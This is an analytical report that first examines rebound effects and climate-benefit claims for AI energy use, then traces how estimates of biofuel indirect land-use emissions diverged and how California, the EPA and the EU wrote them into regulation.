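Total energy rises whenever the number of queries (*q*) grows by a larger factor than energy per query (*e*) falls. If *e* halves and *q* triples, total energy rises by half.

A **rebound effect** is the part of that growth in use that the efficiency gain itself causes. If energy per query falls *k*-fold and use rises *m*-fold as a result, the share of the expected saving that is lost is

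**rebound = (m − 1) ÷ (k − 1)**

If energy per query halves and use rises by half, total energy falls by a quarter instead of half, so the rebound is 50%. A rebound above 100% means total energy rises, which economists call **Jevons' paradox**. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives improved efficiency and elastic demand as the two conditions for a direct rebound. Demand is elastic if a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%. The saving also has to lower the price. A reader commenting on Masley's essay *Jevons’ Paradox* points out that power is only about 10% of the cost of running AI chips, so halving electricity use alone would cut costs by about 5%. But a smaller model saves chip time as well as electricity, which lowers costs much more.

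Many users pay nothing per query, so for them the rebound comes through the companies, which can use the savings to offer more free AI or longer answers. Longer reasoning raises energy per query (*e*) as well as total energy use, so part of the rebound can show up as a smaller fall in *e*.

#### Google's 33-fold gain

*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites both Google's 33-fold fall in energy for the median prompt and the company's warning that further use of AI may make its emissions harder to cut. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025. If all of Google's electricity had gone to prompts, and the energy for each had fallen 33-fold, the number of prompts would have had to grow 45-fold (33 × 1.37) to produce that rise.

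That calculation tests very little, because chat is a tiny part of Google's electricity use. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of the roughly 44 TWh Google used in 2025, judging by its location-based emissions. Chat could have a large rebound without visibly changing the company's total, which could also rise sharply because of training, video or cloud customers even if chat had no rebound. The 33-fold fall also describes only the median prompt, and it ended in May 2025, so the periods don't match.

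Google's electricity use has so far kept growing despite efficiency gains, but the totals are not enough to work out how much of the growth the gains caused. Google would also have to publish the number of prompts for each model over time, and someone would have to estimate how many prompts people would have sent without the gains. Chatbots were a new product that people were still discovering, so use would have grown anyway. But if a typical prompt still needed 8 Wh, 33 times today's figure, Google might never have offered everyone AI answers for free.

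The record for data centres as a whole has the same gap. The IEA's figures for 2015 to 2022 imply that energy per unit of work fell by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.7, while the amount of work grew 4.4-fold. The work grew faster than efficiency improved, but nobody knows how much of that growth happened because computing had become cheaper.

#### How much to worry about rebound

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that direct rebound is only one of several kinds. An indirect rebound raises consumption of a different product, as when people buy new phones to run AI features. In an economy-wide rebound, a technology changes what whole industries produce. A time rebound can occur when a robot cleans someone's floor and that person spends the free hour shopping or travelling.

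Luccioni and colleagues' main evidence for direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though chips had become more efficient. This is weak evidence that efficiency caused the increase. Investors were putting a lot of money into AI that year, and buyers might have bought even more chips if each one had done less. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that Jevons' paradox can oversimplify the links between efficiency, economic growth and behaviour, and they think it explains less when a technology spreads through many industries.

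Andy Masley, who found the error about water in Chile, thinks the worry is misplaced. Solar panels became cheaper and more efficient to make, so factories made vastly more of them and the industry's emissions rose. This growth was good for the climate because the panels prevented far more emissions than making them caused. By the same reasoning, growth in AI's electricity use is harmful only if AI causes more emissions than it prevents. He also cites a 2021 review that put the typical economy-wide rebound at 50 to 60% of expected energy savings, leaving 40 to 50% of those savings intact.

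The logic is right, and it corrects the assumption that rising use is a harm in itself. But the argument then depends entirely on the emissions AI prevents, and nobody has a measurement of those comparable to engineers' measurements of the electricity a solar panel generates.

### Claims that AI cuts emissions elsewhere

In late 2023 Google began saying that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, a cut it equated with the European Union's total annual emissions. The claim spread through an op-ed co-written by Google's chief sustainability officer, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*.

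Google based the figure on a paper it had published with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and Green Matters reports that the paper relied on a BCG analysis from 2021. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi followed the links back and, in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), describes the original as a blog post in which BCG extrapolated from its "experience with clients". BCG assumed that the rest of the world could make savings similar to those of its clients. Google was still using the figure in a policy paper for the EU in April 2025.

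The IEA has a better-documented estimate, based on a scenario in which companies and governments adopt AI widely. According to Masley's summary, existing AI applications would cut energy-related CO2 by about 5% in 2035 in that scenario. Energy-related CO2 is roughly two thirds of all greenhouse gas emissions, so the cut would be a little over 3% of the total, which is below the bottom of Google's range and five years later. The IEA also warns that rebound effects could reduce the savings.

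Some of the savings behind such scenarios come from real measurements. Google's data on drivers who used its navigation app showed that AI-assisted routes cut emissions by 3.4% on average. The measurement compares routes, so it leaves out any extra trips people make because driving has become easier. Forecasters rely on assumptions when they apply savings from a few places to a whole sector. Masley cites a study that found AI could cut energy use in *American commercial* buildings by 8 to 19% by 2050, and concludes that this alone would reduce global emissions by at least 2%. That holds only if the savings extend to every building in the world, including homes.

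#### Joshi's review

Joshi also checked 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including the IEA, Google and Microsoft. He recorded what kind of AI each claim was about and what evidence it cited.

| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic papers | 26% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
| Media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
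| None | 36% |

Some of the IEA's references were poor. The reference for a statement that AI can avoid up to half of wasted building materials led to the website of a cost-estimating company, where Joshi found no primary evidence. The figure of a 5% fuel saving at a cruise line came from a maritime website with no named authors.

Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) states that environmental organisations commissioned the review. The review's conclusions go further than its method allows, because a claim without a citation may still be true and the count gives minor and major claims the same weight. Most importantly, Joshi left out the modelling behind the gigatonne totals, so the review cannot show that the IEA's 5% is wrong. Its findings do show that readers should not treat a long list of examples as evidence for a total of that size.

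The more damaging finding is that 150 of the 154 claims were about "traditional" AI, such as wind forecasting and image recognition, or about language models built for a narrow purpose. Only four concerned consumer chatbots. Yet in the Schneider Electric scenarios that Joshi cites, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. A world without ChatGPT could still have AI that forecasts wind, so savings from wind forecasting shouldn't count as an effect of ChatGPT unless the growth of chatbots also made the forecasts better or cheaper.

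Joshi gives the example of Google's Solar API, a tool that maps rooftops for solar installers. Google said it would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, about 6,000 times the emissions from running it. But that figure counts the savings from *all* the solar installations the tool assisted, which assumes that nobody would have installed any of those panels without it. If the tool was the deciding factor for 1% of the savings, a figure invented for illustration, it saved 60,000 tonnes, which is a hundredth of what Google claimed but still 60 times the emissions from running it. The tool probably benefits the climate, but the published figure doesn't measure by how much.

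#### Emissions that AI adds

AI can also raise emissions outside data centres. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that AI can lower the cost of extracting oil and gas, which increases demand and slows the move away from fossil fuels. Luccioni and colleagues describe a Microsoft deal that was meant to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. Burning that much oil emits roughly 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The net increase would be smaller because some of the oil would replace oil from other wells. Microsoft's own accounts did not include any of these emissions.

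*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) is the widest attempt to count both the emissions AI causes and those it prevents. It adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of how the world economy and the climate affect each other. It assumes that AI prevents 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 at no cost, a figure midway between the IEA's estimate and a more optimistic one by Nicholas Stern and colleagues. AI still increases total emissions in the model, because computing and faster economic growth add more than AI saves.

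| World in 2100, with weak climate policy | Annual CO2 |
|---|---|
| No added AI effects | 61.8 billion t |
| AI raises growth modestly, as earlier computing did | 76.2 billion t |
| AI raises growth like an industrial revolution | 111.1 billion t |

In the modest case, before the model subtracts the savings, extra economic growth adds 12.8 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and computing adds 9.9 billion. AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28% to cancel out both. In the industrial-revolution case, growth adds 21.2 billion tonnes and computing adds 40.4 billion, so AI would have to cut carbon intensity by about 90%.

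The point about growth is important because estimates that add up savings from individual applications miss it, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Even in the modest case, the computing figure implies that AI's emissions will grow about 45-fold from the model's starting level of 220 million tonnes. The IEA, by contrast, expects emissions from all data centres to peak around 2030 at about 320 million tonnes. The result also depends on weak climate policy. If governments capped warming at 2°C, extra growth would mostly raise the cost of staying under the cap. AI can also be "net polluting" without leaving people worse off. In the model, climate costs cancel only a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains, even with weak policy.

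### The choice of baseline

All these results depend on assumptions about a world that nobody can observe, so better meters in data centres would not show whether the assumptions are right. Tomlinson and colleagues compare AI with a world in which a person writes the page, and they attribute the writer's footprint to that page. Google calculates its solar figure against a world without the panels. Ye and colleagues assume a world in which governments do little about emissions for the rest of the century.

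Experiments can narrow the range of estimates for small questions. A company could give an AI heating system to half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare their energy bills with the rest. This would be good evidence about heating those offices, but it would not show what the company did with the money it saved or how cheaper heating affected energy demand elsewhere, because such effects spread to both groups and far beyond the company. Luccioni and colleagues suggest recording each industry's impacts now and tracking changes as it adopts AI. This would help too, though the record would also reflect other changes over the same years, such as cleaner grids and higher energy prices.

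Analysts can only estimate the largest effects with models, and the baseline they choose can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower emissions. Biofuel researchers faced the same problem years earlier, because nobody can observe which forests would still be standing if farmers had never grown crops for fuel.

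## How estimates of biofuel land-use emissions came to differ

Biofuels are fuels made from crops, plant residues or waste oils. Most American biofuel is corn ethanol, which fuel companies blend into gasoline. Per unit of energy, burning ethanol emits almost as much carbon dioxide as burning gasoline. But the corn took that carbon out of the air as it grew, so life-cycle studies give ethanol a credit for it. Until 2008, most of these studies found that corn ethanol emitted modestly less than gasoline overall. They did not count the emissions from forest and grassland that farmers elsewhere might clear to replace the corn used for fuel.

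### From ethanol demand to cleared land

This clearing is called **indirect land-use change** (ILUC). It happens in several steps:

1. Demand for ethanol rises, and distilleries buy corn that would otherwise have fed animals.
2. The price of corn goes up. Soybean and wheat prices follow, because farmers switch fields to corn.
3. People eat a little less meat and grain, farmers get more out of their existing fields, and some farmers plough up pasture or forest.
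4. The cleared land loses the carbon in its plants and some of the carbon in its soil.

The California Air Resources Board, or CARB, which regulates fuels in the state, describes much the same chain. Nobody can trace it from one end to the other. A Brazilian rancher who ploughs up pasture because corn prices have risen has no dealings with a distillery in Iowa, and might have ploughed it anyway. Researchers therefore run an economic model with and without the extra ethanol and compare the amount of cropland. They turn the difference into a figure for the fuel with this formula:

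**land-use emissions = (hectares cleared × tonnes released per hectare) ÷ (years × fuel energy per year)**

Suppose that an ethanol programme causes farmers to clear 1 million hectares, that each hectare releases 200 tonnes of CO2, and that the programme produces 200 billion megajoules (MJ) of fuel a year. The clearing releases 200 million tonnes, which comes to 50 g per MJ if spread over 20 years of fuel production and 33 g per MJ if spread over 30. If the fuel otherwise emits 40 g per MJ less than gasoline, its total emissions are 10 g per MJ higher than gasoline's using the 20-year period and 7 g per MJ lower using the 30-year period. The programme takes 25 years to offset the emissions from clearing, which is its **payback period**.

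The number of years is a convention, like the number of queries among which the footprint of training an AI model is divided. But timing also has a physical effect, because carbon released at the start warms the planet for decades before the later savings occur.

### Searchinger's 104 grams

The dispute began with *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008), which used a model of world agriculture to simulate an extra 56 billion litres of American corn ethanol a year. In the simulation, the ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland, and farmers around the world responded by cultivating 10.8 million hectares of new land. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that each new hectare would release 351 tonnes of greenhouse gases, based on the kinds of land that farmers had cleared in the 1990s.

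Clearing the land releases 3.8 billion tonnes. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, at about 1.2 trillion MJ a year, that is about 105 g per MJ, close to the published figure of 104 g. Without these emissions, ethanol's total was 74 g per MJ, 20% less than gasoline's 92 g. Including them raised ethanol's total to 177 g, nearly twice that of gasoline, and gave a payback period of 167 years.

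In the model, new cropland replaced 84% of the diverted area. Less land had to be cleared because distillers' grains, the corn leftovers that distilleries sell as animal feed, replaced about a third of the lost feed, and because people ate slightly less meat and dairy. But farmers outside the United States usually harvest less per hectare, so they needed more land to grow the same amount. Searchinger and colleagues also assumed that higher prices would not raise average yields, because planting on poorer land and rotating crops less would cancel out the gains from more irrigation and fertiliser.

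Michael Wang of Argonne National Laboratory and Zia Haq of the US Department of Energy submitted a rebuttal to the journal a week after the article appeared online (Wang and Haq, 2008, *Letter to Science*). Argonne maintains GREET, the life-cycle calculator that Searchinger and colleagues had used for everything except land. GREET's estimate for land conversion had been 0.82 g.

Later critics sometimes overstated the case. According to *US biofuel production and policy* (2020), the 2008 study ignored "market-mediated responses", meaning the ways people adjust to higher prices. The study included several of these responses but left out any net gain in yields. Searchinger and colleagues also tested a much more favourable scenario and still found a payback period of 34 years. In that scenario, higher yields supplied 20% of the replacement grain, each hectare released half as much carbon, and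 ethanol cut emissions by 40% before land was counted.

### Why Hertel's figure was a quarter of Searchinger's

Two years later, *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use* (Hertel, Golub and colleagues, 2010) put the figure at 27 g. The estimate came from GTAP, a model of the whole world economy developed at Purdue University.

| | Searchinger and colleagues | Hertel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
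| Extra ethanol per year | 56 billion litres | 50 billion litres |
| New cropland | 10.8 million ha | 4.2 million ha |
| New cropland per billion litres | 193,000 ha | 84,000 ha |
| Emissions per hectare | 351 t | about 200 t |
| Emissions per MJ, over 30 years | 104 g | 27 g |

(The third row, and Hertel's emissions per hectare, are simple division.)

In Hertel's model, each litre of biofuel leads to less than half as much land clearing, and each hectare cleared releases a little over half as much carbon. Together these differences account for the whole gap between the estimates.

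The supporting material, *Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Impacts of Maize Ethanol* (Hertel, Golub and colleagues, 2009), explains the smaller area. Without any response to prices, the ethanol would need 15.2 million hectares. In the model, higher prices lead ranchers and foresters to use land more sparingly, people to eat less, livestock farmers to switch to distillers' grains, and yields to rise. Hertel and colleagues assumed that a lasting 10% rise in the corn price would raise yields by 2.5%, the average of several recent studies. No study had measured how productive new cropland would be relative to old cropland, so they assumed a ratio of two thirds.

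Each hectare releases less carbon mainly because about four fifths of the net new cropland comes from pasture, which stores much less carbon than forest.

Hertel and colleagues then changed the assumptions to see how much the result moved. The table gives their totals divided by 30 years.

| Assumption | Emissions per MJ |
|---|---|
| Base case | 27 g |
| Yields respond twice as strongly, and new land is as productive as old | 15 g |
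| Yields don't respond, and new land is a third as productive as old | 90 g |
| Livestock farmers can't switch to distillers' grains | 43 g |
| People eat as much as before | 38 g |
| All new cropland comes from forest | 58 g |

The 90 g case is only 13% below Searchinger's figure, so the choice between a farm model and a model of the whole economy probably matters less than the assumptions about yields and new land.

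In the food row, part of ethanol's apparent climate benefit comes from people eating less. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that around half of that effect in their model reflected poorer diets in developing countries. Better data could show how much less people eat, but not whether ethanol should get credit for that reduction.

Later in 2010, Plevin, Jones and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the GTAP study, published a range instead of a single figure. They used a simplified model and combined plausible values for the carbon in different ecosystems with the spread between economic models. Their estimates ran from 10 to 340 g per MJ, and the widest of their 95% intervals was 21 to 142 g. GTAP's 95% interval, divided by 30, was 2 to 51 g, but it covered only uncertainty about the numbers within one model. Plevin's range better describes what researchers knew in 2010.

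### How the later models got lower figures

Most of the later decline came from GTAP-BIO, the biofuel version of GTAP. Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a recent review by an American research institute, traces its fall from 27 to 12 g per MJ to four changes:

- The modellers added "cropland pasture", grazing land that farmers have cropped before. It is cheaper to convert than forest and stores less carbon.
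- They revised the productivity of new cropland.
- They changed how readily land moves between crops, pasture and forest.
- They allowed farmers to harvest more than one crop a year from the same field, which produces more food without any clearing.

The last change came in a 2017 paper led by Farzad Taheripour of Purdue, *The impact of considering land intensification and updated data*. The paper's estimates also depend heavily on the carbon assigned to each hectare. For gasoline made from miscanthus, a tall perennial grass, land-use emissions are about 27 g per MJ if the calculation ignores the carbon that the grass stores, and about −6 g if it includes that carbon.

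GREET's 2020 default for corn ethanol is lower still, at 7.4 g, of which 2.0 g comes from land in the United States. GREET takes the number of hectares from GTAP and multiplies it by its own estimates of carbon per hectare. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Brazilian Sugar Cane Ethanol* describes two ways to make such estimates. California uses data on the carbon stored in different types of land, while GREET partly relies on simulations of soil carbon. These simulations include reduced ploughing and rising crop yields, both of which can leave more carbon in the soil.

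Critics quoted by Resources for the Future object that GTAP has thousands of parameters, most of them without empirical support. GTAP also leaves out unmanaged land, such as forest never logged or farmed. GLOBIOM, developed at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, represents land and land-use change explicitly but covers only the sectors that use land. Escobar et al. (2024), in *Understanding uncertainty in market mediated responses to US oilseed biodiesel demand*, varied GLOBIOM's assumptions for US oilseed biodiesel. When they changed physical assumptions, such as the carbon in a hectare, estimated emissions changed roughly in proportion. Economic assumptions had less predictable effects, because food, animal feed and fuel compete for the same crops. Varying one economic assumption at a time, as in most of Hertel's tests, can therefore miss effects that appear only when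 several change together.

Peat matters much more for palm oil than for corn. Growers in Indonesia and Malaysia drain peat swamps to plant oil palms, and the drained soil goes on releasing CO2 for decades. If a hectare of drained peat released 50 tonnes a year, a figure invented for illustration, it would release 1,500 tonnes in 30 years, over four times Searchinger's average for a hectare. Spreading the emissions over more years does not reduce the peat part of the figure, because the peat keeps emitting during those years too. A modeller's assumption about the share of new plantations on peat can therefore affect an estimate for palm oil more than most other assumptions.

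### Lark's study of American fields

Early researchers had to rely on simulations because the world was not yet making enough biofuel to change land use visibly, as Hertel and Tyner explained in a 2013 survey. By 2022 there were years of data to examine. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, studied the law that requires American fuel companies to blend in biofuel. Congress expanded it in 2007. They compared 2008 to 2016 with a scenario in which only the smaller 2005 requirement applied:

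1. They estimated that the expansion added 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and raised corn prices by about 31%, with a 95% interval from 5 to 70%.
2. They used a federal survey of fixed plots of land to estimate how farmers respond to prices. Cropland grew by 2.1 million hectares more than it otherwise would have, mostly through new ploughing and partly because farmers retired fewer fields.
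3. They estimated that ploughing released about 181 tonnes per hectare. With the carbon that the unretired fields would have stored, the total was 398 million tonnes.
4. Spread over 30 years, this is 29.7 g per MJ. Nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser brings it to 38.7 g.

Lark and colleagues' estimate covers only land-use change within the United States, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had expected to reduce emissions by 3.8 g. When they put their estimate into the EPA's calculation, corn ethanol's emissions came out 24% higher than gasoline's.

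The widely reported 24% figure depends on the calculation the study started from. In the study's table, the same substitution makes ethanol 12.5% worse than gasoline with California's figures and 3% better with GREET's. The result is also only partly based on direct observation. The changes in land use are real, but nobody could observe what farmers would have done under the 2005 requirement.

#### The argument over soil carbon

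Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) replied the next month in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*. The group included Wang, who had rebutted Searchinger 14 years earlier, so people who worked on GTAP-BIO and GREET were defending those models, which gave much lower figures.

Taheripour and colleagues object mainly to how Lark's study treated land from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other permanent cover, usually for 10 to 15 years. Much of the study's new cropland came from this program. Taheripour and colleagues argue that Lark used soil-carbon formulas meant for undisturbed grassland, which has had far longer to build up carbon, and may have overstated the carbon loss by a factor of two to eight. They also checked satellite images of sites in two counties and found that fields marked as new cropland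 had often been idle for less than ten years.

Lark and colleagues answered that many of the soil studies behind the formulas did cover grassland that farmers had cultivated before, some of it only four years earlier. Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues pointed out in a second paper, *Response to comments from Lark et al* (2022), that 27% of the measurements came from two studies in Canada, where soils are colder. Lark's team had also applied the formulas to a depth of one metre, although most of the samples were much shallower.

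The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sided with the critics in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). It reasoned that reserve land can't lose more carbon than it gained while it was out of production. To lose as much as Lark estimated, the land would have had to gain about 12 tonnes of CO2 per hectare every year for 15 years. USDA's own model puts the gain at about 1 tonne a year. Some land had been in the reserve for longer, but even over 30 years it would have had to gain 6 tonnes a year.

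At the department's rate, the newly ploughed land would add about 2 g per MJ instead of 24 g. The 2 g figure is probably too low. The department's rate also comes from a model, and field data on reserve land are sparse. Researchers at one site in Michigan found losses of up to 154 tonnes per hectare after ploughing, not far below Lark's average, though the critics doubt that the site's soil is typical. Lark's carbon figure is likely too high for much of this land, but nobody has enough measurements to say by how much.

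The other objections vary in strength:

- **Fertiliser.** Life-cycle studies already count nitrous oxide from cornfields, so adding another 9 g probably counts some of it twice. Without it, ethanol would be about 15% worse than gasoline on the EPA's figures, and about 13% better on GREET's.
- **Other causes of ethanol's growth.** Oil prices and a ban on a rival fuel additive also increased demand for ethanol. This is a fair criticism of the study's title, but it hardly affects emissions per MJ. If the law caused only half of the extra ethanol, it also caused only about half of the clearing.
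- **Congress sets the size of the reserve.** The reserve shrank partly because Congress cut its funding, so Lark may have blamed ethanol for too much of the change. But GTAP does not let reserve land return to crops at all, so GREET's 2.0 g for American land leaves out the very type of land that matters most in Lark's study.

### Whether the range has narrowed

In 2023 the EPA ran several models side by side. In one of them, ADAGE, extra corn ethanol slightly reduced emissions from land. Resources for the Future, which reports the comparison, concludes that estimates still differ substantially between models.

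| Estimate for US corn ethanol | Emissions per MJ | Main reasons for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 g | no net gain in yields; carbon-rich land cleared |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 g | yields rise; mostly pasture cleared |
| Plevin and colleagues, 2010 | 10 to 340 g | combines many assumptions |
| GTAP-BIO, 2017 | 12 g | more harvests per field; cropland pasture |
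| GREET, 2020 | 7.4 g | GTAP's hectares with less carbon in each |
| Lark and colleagues, 2022 | 29.7 g, or 38.7 g with fertiliser | US land only; high carbon loss from reserve land |
| ADAGE, 2023 | −0.95 g | a different model of the whole economy |

Comparisons like this need a common time period. *Indirect land use changes of biofuel production*, a 2014 review, converted every result to a 20-year period. On that basis, Searchinger's figure would be about 156 g and Hertel's about 40 g.

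Estimates above 100 g for corn ethanol have lost support, but the remaining estimates have not converged. The low estimates are also less independent than they appear, because GTAP-BIO and GREET use the same estimates of cleared land.

Ethanol production has meanwhile become more efficient, so it now takes higher land-use emissions to cancel out ethanol's advantage over gasoline. The threshold was 18 g in Searchinger's comparison, but it is about 47 g with GREET's 2020 figures for everything except land use. Hertel's estimate of 27 g makes ethanol worse than gasoline in the first comparison but not in the second.

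For vegetable oil, newer data point to higher land-use emissions. A 2025 study by Chen, Sexton and Smith used historical data to estimate how much biofuel demand had contributed to deforestation in Indonesia and Malaysia. According to Resources for the Future, growth in that demand from 2002 to 2018 caused about a fifth of the conversion of forest to oil palm, and the resulting diesel emitted more carbon per MJ than fossil diesel. The type of oil made little difference, because food companies that lose soybean oil to fuel can easily buy palm oil instead. This finding makes economic sense, though American soybean producers think it unfair to blame them for clearing in Indonesia.

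Jeremy Martin of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has worked on biofuel policy for nearly 18 years and long defended ILUC estimates. In *Lessons Learned from 18 Years of Arguing About Indirect Land Use Change* (2025), he now doubts that experts will ever agree on a method. He also points out that a fuel's usual score adds attributional emissions from farms and distilleries to a consequential estimate of emissions from land-use change, and that the sum "does not answer any well-defined question".

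More data could settle some of the argument. Soil samples from former reserve land would show whether Lark's estimates of carbon loss are realistic, and researchers can test models against past changes in cropland and trade. How yields respond to prices is harder to estimate. Most studies measure the response over a short period, but the models need an estimate for many years, after farmers have had time to buy machinery or switch to new varieties.

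## How regulators wrote biofuel land-use estimates into law

Regulators had to approve fuels and issue credits long before modellers agreed on indirect land-use change (ILUC). Each wrote ILUC into its rules differently, so the land-use emissions assigned to the same corn ethanol depend on which law applies.

| Rule | Form the estimate takes | Land-use emissions of corn ethanol, per MJ |
|---|---|---|
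| California's fuel standard | fixed default value | 30 g from 2009, 19.8 g from 2015 |
| US fuel mandate, 2010 | part of a pass-or-fail test | about 26 g |
| EU directive, 2015 | a figure to report, alongside a cap on crop fuels | 12 g |
| EU directive, 2018 | risk category | none, because corn is not "high-risk" |
| CORSIA, for aviation | two models combined by formula | 25.1 g of jet fuel, before a 2025 revision |
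| US clean-fuel tax credit, from 2026 | excluded by law | 0 g |

### California's fixed default

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which CARB adopted in April 2009, gives every fuel a score in grams of CO2e per MJ. Companies earn credits for fuels that score below a yearly limit and must offset fuels that score above it with credits they have earned or bought. Producers estimate the direct part of the score for their own facilities with a version of GREET, according to the clean-transport research group ICCT (2023). For the land-use part, CARB sets a default value for each crop. A distillery can lower its score by burning cleaner fuel, but it can't change the 30 g for land use.

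Ethanol and biodiesel producers wanted the land-use part removed from the rule. Bruce Dale, a chemical engineer at Michigan State University, argued in Biodiesel Magazine's *Indirect land use policies could negatively affect biodiesel* that nobody could measure indirect land-use change, and that the rule held American producers responsible for what people did on the other side of the world. Environmental groups welcomed the land-use part, and in *California law puts the brakes on unsustainable biofuels in transport*, the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment praised California for counting emissions that Europe's new law left out.

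CARB kept the 30 g value but set up an expert workgroup to review the modelling, and the workgroup recommended changes to the assumptions about yields, land types and carbon. Meanwhile the industry sued in state and federal court, but neither court decided whether 30 g was right. In 2013 a state appeal court ruled for the ethanol company POET on procedural grounds because, among other faults, CARB had left consultants' emails about the land-use values out of the public file. The court left the standard in force while CARB corrected the process. The same year a federal appeals court rejected most of a separate claim that the standard discriminated against ethanol from other states.

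CARB readopted the standard in 2015, with new values that averaged 30 model runs with different assumptions. Corn ethanol fell from 30 to 19.8 g per MJ, sugarcane ethanol from 46 to 11.8 g, and soybean biodiesel from 62 to 29.1 g. At a credit price of $100 a tonne, the 10.2 g cut for corn ethanol is worth about 8 cents a gallon. The new values reflected improvements in the model, but averaging 30 runs did not establish which run was closest to the truth. *On mitigating emissions leakage under biofuel policies* (2015) points out that regulators had adopted ratings from simulations whose key inputs had a doubtful empirical basis.

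Ethanol remained in California's gasoline, and diesel made from fats and vegetable oils grew to more than half of the state's diesel. Concerned by that growth, CARB adopted amendments in 2024 that limited credits for diesel from soybean, canola and sunflower oil to 20% of each company's biomass-based diesel. The amendments did not change the 19.8 g land-use estimate for corn ethanol.

CARB's estimates now also face criticism for being too low. In *California Support for Crop-Based Biofuels Undermines Clean Fuels Program*, written for a CARB forum on land use in November 2025, the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, says that the state's models are outdated and that recent studies of actual land use find larger emissions. Martin, writing for the same forum, concludes that regulators often settle ILUC values on political grounds. He suggests directly limiting the amount of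 vegetable oil used in fuel instead of adjusting fuels' scores. The 20% limit is a step in that direction, and regulators can enforce it without anyone having to agree on an ILUC value.

### A pass mark for American ethanol

Congress raised the issue of land-use emissions before most modellers did. The December 2007 law that expanded the biofuel mandate required the EPA to count "significant indirect emissions such as significant emissions from land use changes". Ethanol from new corn distilleries had to emit at least 20% less than gasoline. The EPA therefore needed a model, but only to decide whether each fuel met its threshold. *Regulating carbon emissions from indirect land use change (ILUC)* (Breetz, 2017) describes this mandate and California's standard as pioneering, both in building life-cycle assessment into performance rules and in including ILUC.

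The EPA's May 2009 draft gave two estimates for ethanol from an ordinary gas-fired distillery. Its emissions were 16% lower than gasoline's when counted over 100 years with later emissions discounted, but 5% higher when counted over 30 years without discounting. Neither result met the reduction the law required.

Farm-state members of Congress reacted quickly. Collin Peterson, who chaired the House agriculture committee, would support that year's climate bill only if it barred the EPA for several years from counting land-use change abroad. The House passed the bill but the Senate never did, so the EPA still had to count land-use change abroad.

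The EPA's final rule of 2010 used the 30-year period and estimated that ethanol from a new, efficient gas-fired plant produced 21% less greenhouse gas than gasoline, one percentage point above the required 20%. The agency had revised its assumptions about crop yields, how much animal feed distillers' grains replace, and which land farmers clear. Newer data gave some support to all of these changes, and the previous draft had been rough. But a percentage point is about 0.9 g per MJ, so adding one gram to the land-use estimate of about 26 g would have put ethanol below the threshold. The EPA's 95% range for the reduction was 7% to 32%.

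The evidence left it uncertain whether ethanol met the threshold, but the regulator still had to decide yes or no, and afterwards people remember only the decision. The EPA compared newer models in 2023 but did not use them to replace the 2010 result.

The decision mattered less for ethanol than the argument over it suggests, because the 2007 law exempted distilleries that already existed or were under construction. Corn ethanol grew to about 15 billion gallons a year. Palm oil had no such protection, and in 2012 the EPA provisionally found that palm biodiesel's emissions were 17% lower than fossil diesel's, three points short of the minimum. The agency never finished the rule that would have let palm fuels into the mandate on their own merits. Biofuels International's *EPA finalises record renewable fuel standards for biodiesel growth* (2026) reports that the overall biofuel requirements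 for 2026 and 2027 are the highest in the programme's history.

### Europe's cap and its figures for information

The EU's 2009 renewable energy law set a target of 10% renewable energy in transport by 2020 but postponed a decision on indirect land-use change (ILUC), which the Commission knew about but only promised to study. According to Transport & Environment, when the Commission consulted governments, Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain were among those that wanted a strong ILUC factor in the calculation of each fuel's emissions. In a case study for the College of Europe, Vandenbussche describes ILUC as the issue that curbed policy makers' early enthusiasm for biofuels.

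A land-use factor would have raised the official emissions of European biodiesel the most. The EU's default for rapeseed biodiesel was 52 g of CO2 equivalent per MJ, against 83.8 g for fossil fuel. The modelling behind the law suggested adding 55 g for oil crops, which would have brought the total to 107 g, more than a quarter above fossil fuel. The land-use value for cereal ethanol was only 12 g. Biodiesel producers and rapeseed farmers had invested because of the 10% target, and they opposed the factor.

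The Commission proposed a different remedy in 2012. Crop-based fuels could supply at most 5% of transport energy counted towards the target, roughly what Europe already used, and companies would report ILUC values without having to meet any limit on them. Parliament asked for a 6% cap and binding factors later on. National governments wanted 7%. The directive of September 2015 settled on 7% and kept the factors as information:

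| Crop group | Land-use value | Range given in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Cereals and other starchy crops | 12 g per MJ | 8 to 16 g |
| Sugars | 13 g per MJ | 4 to 17 g |
| Oil crops | 55 g per MJ | 33 to 66 g |

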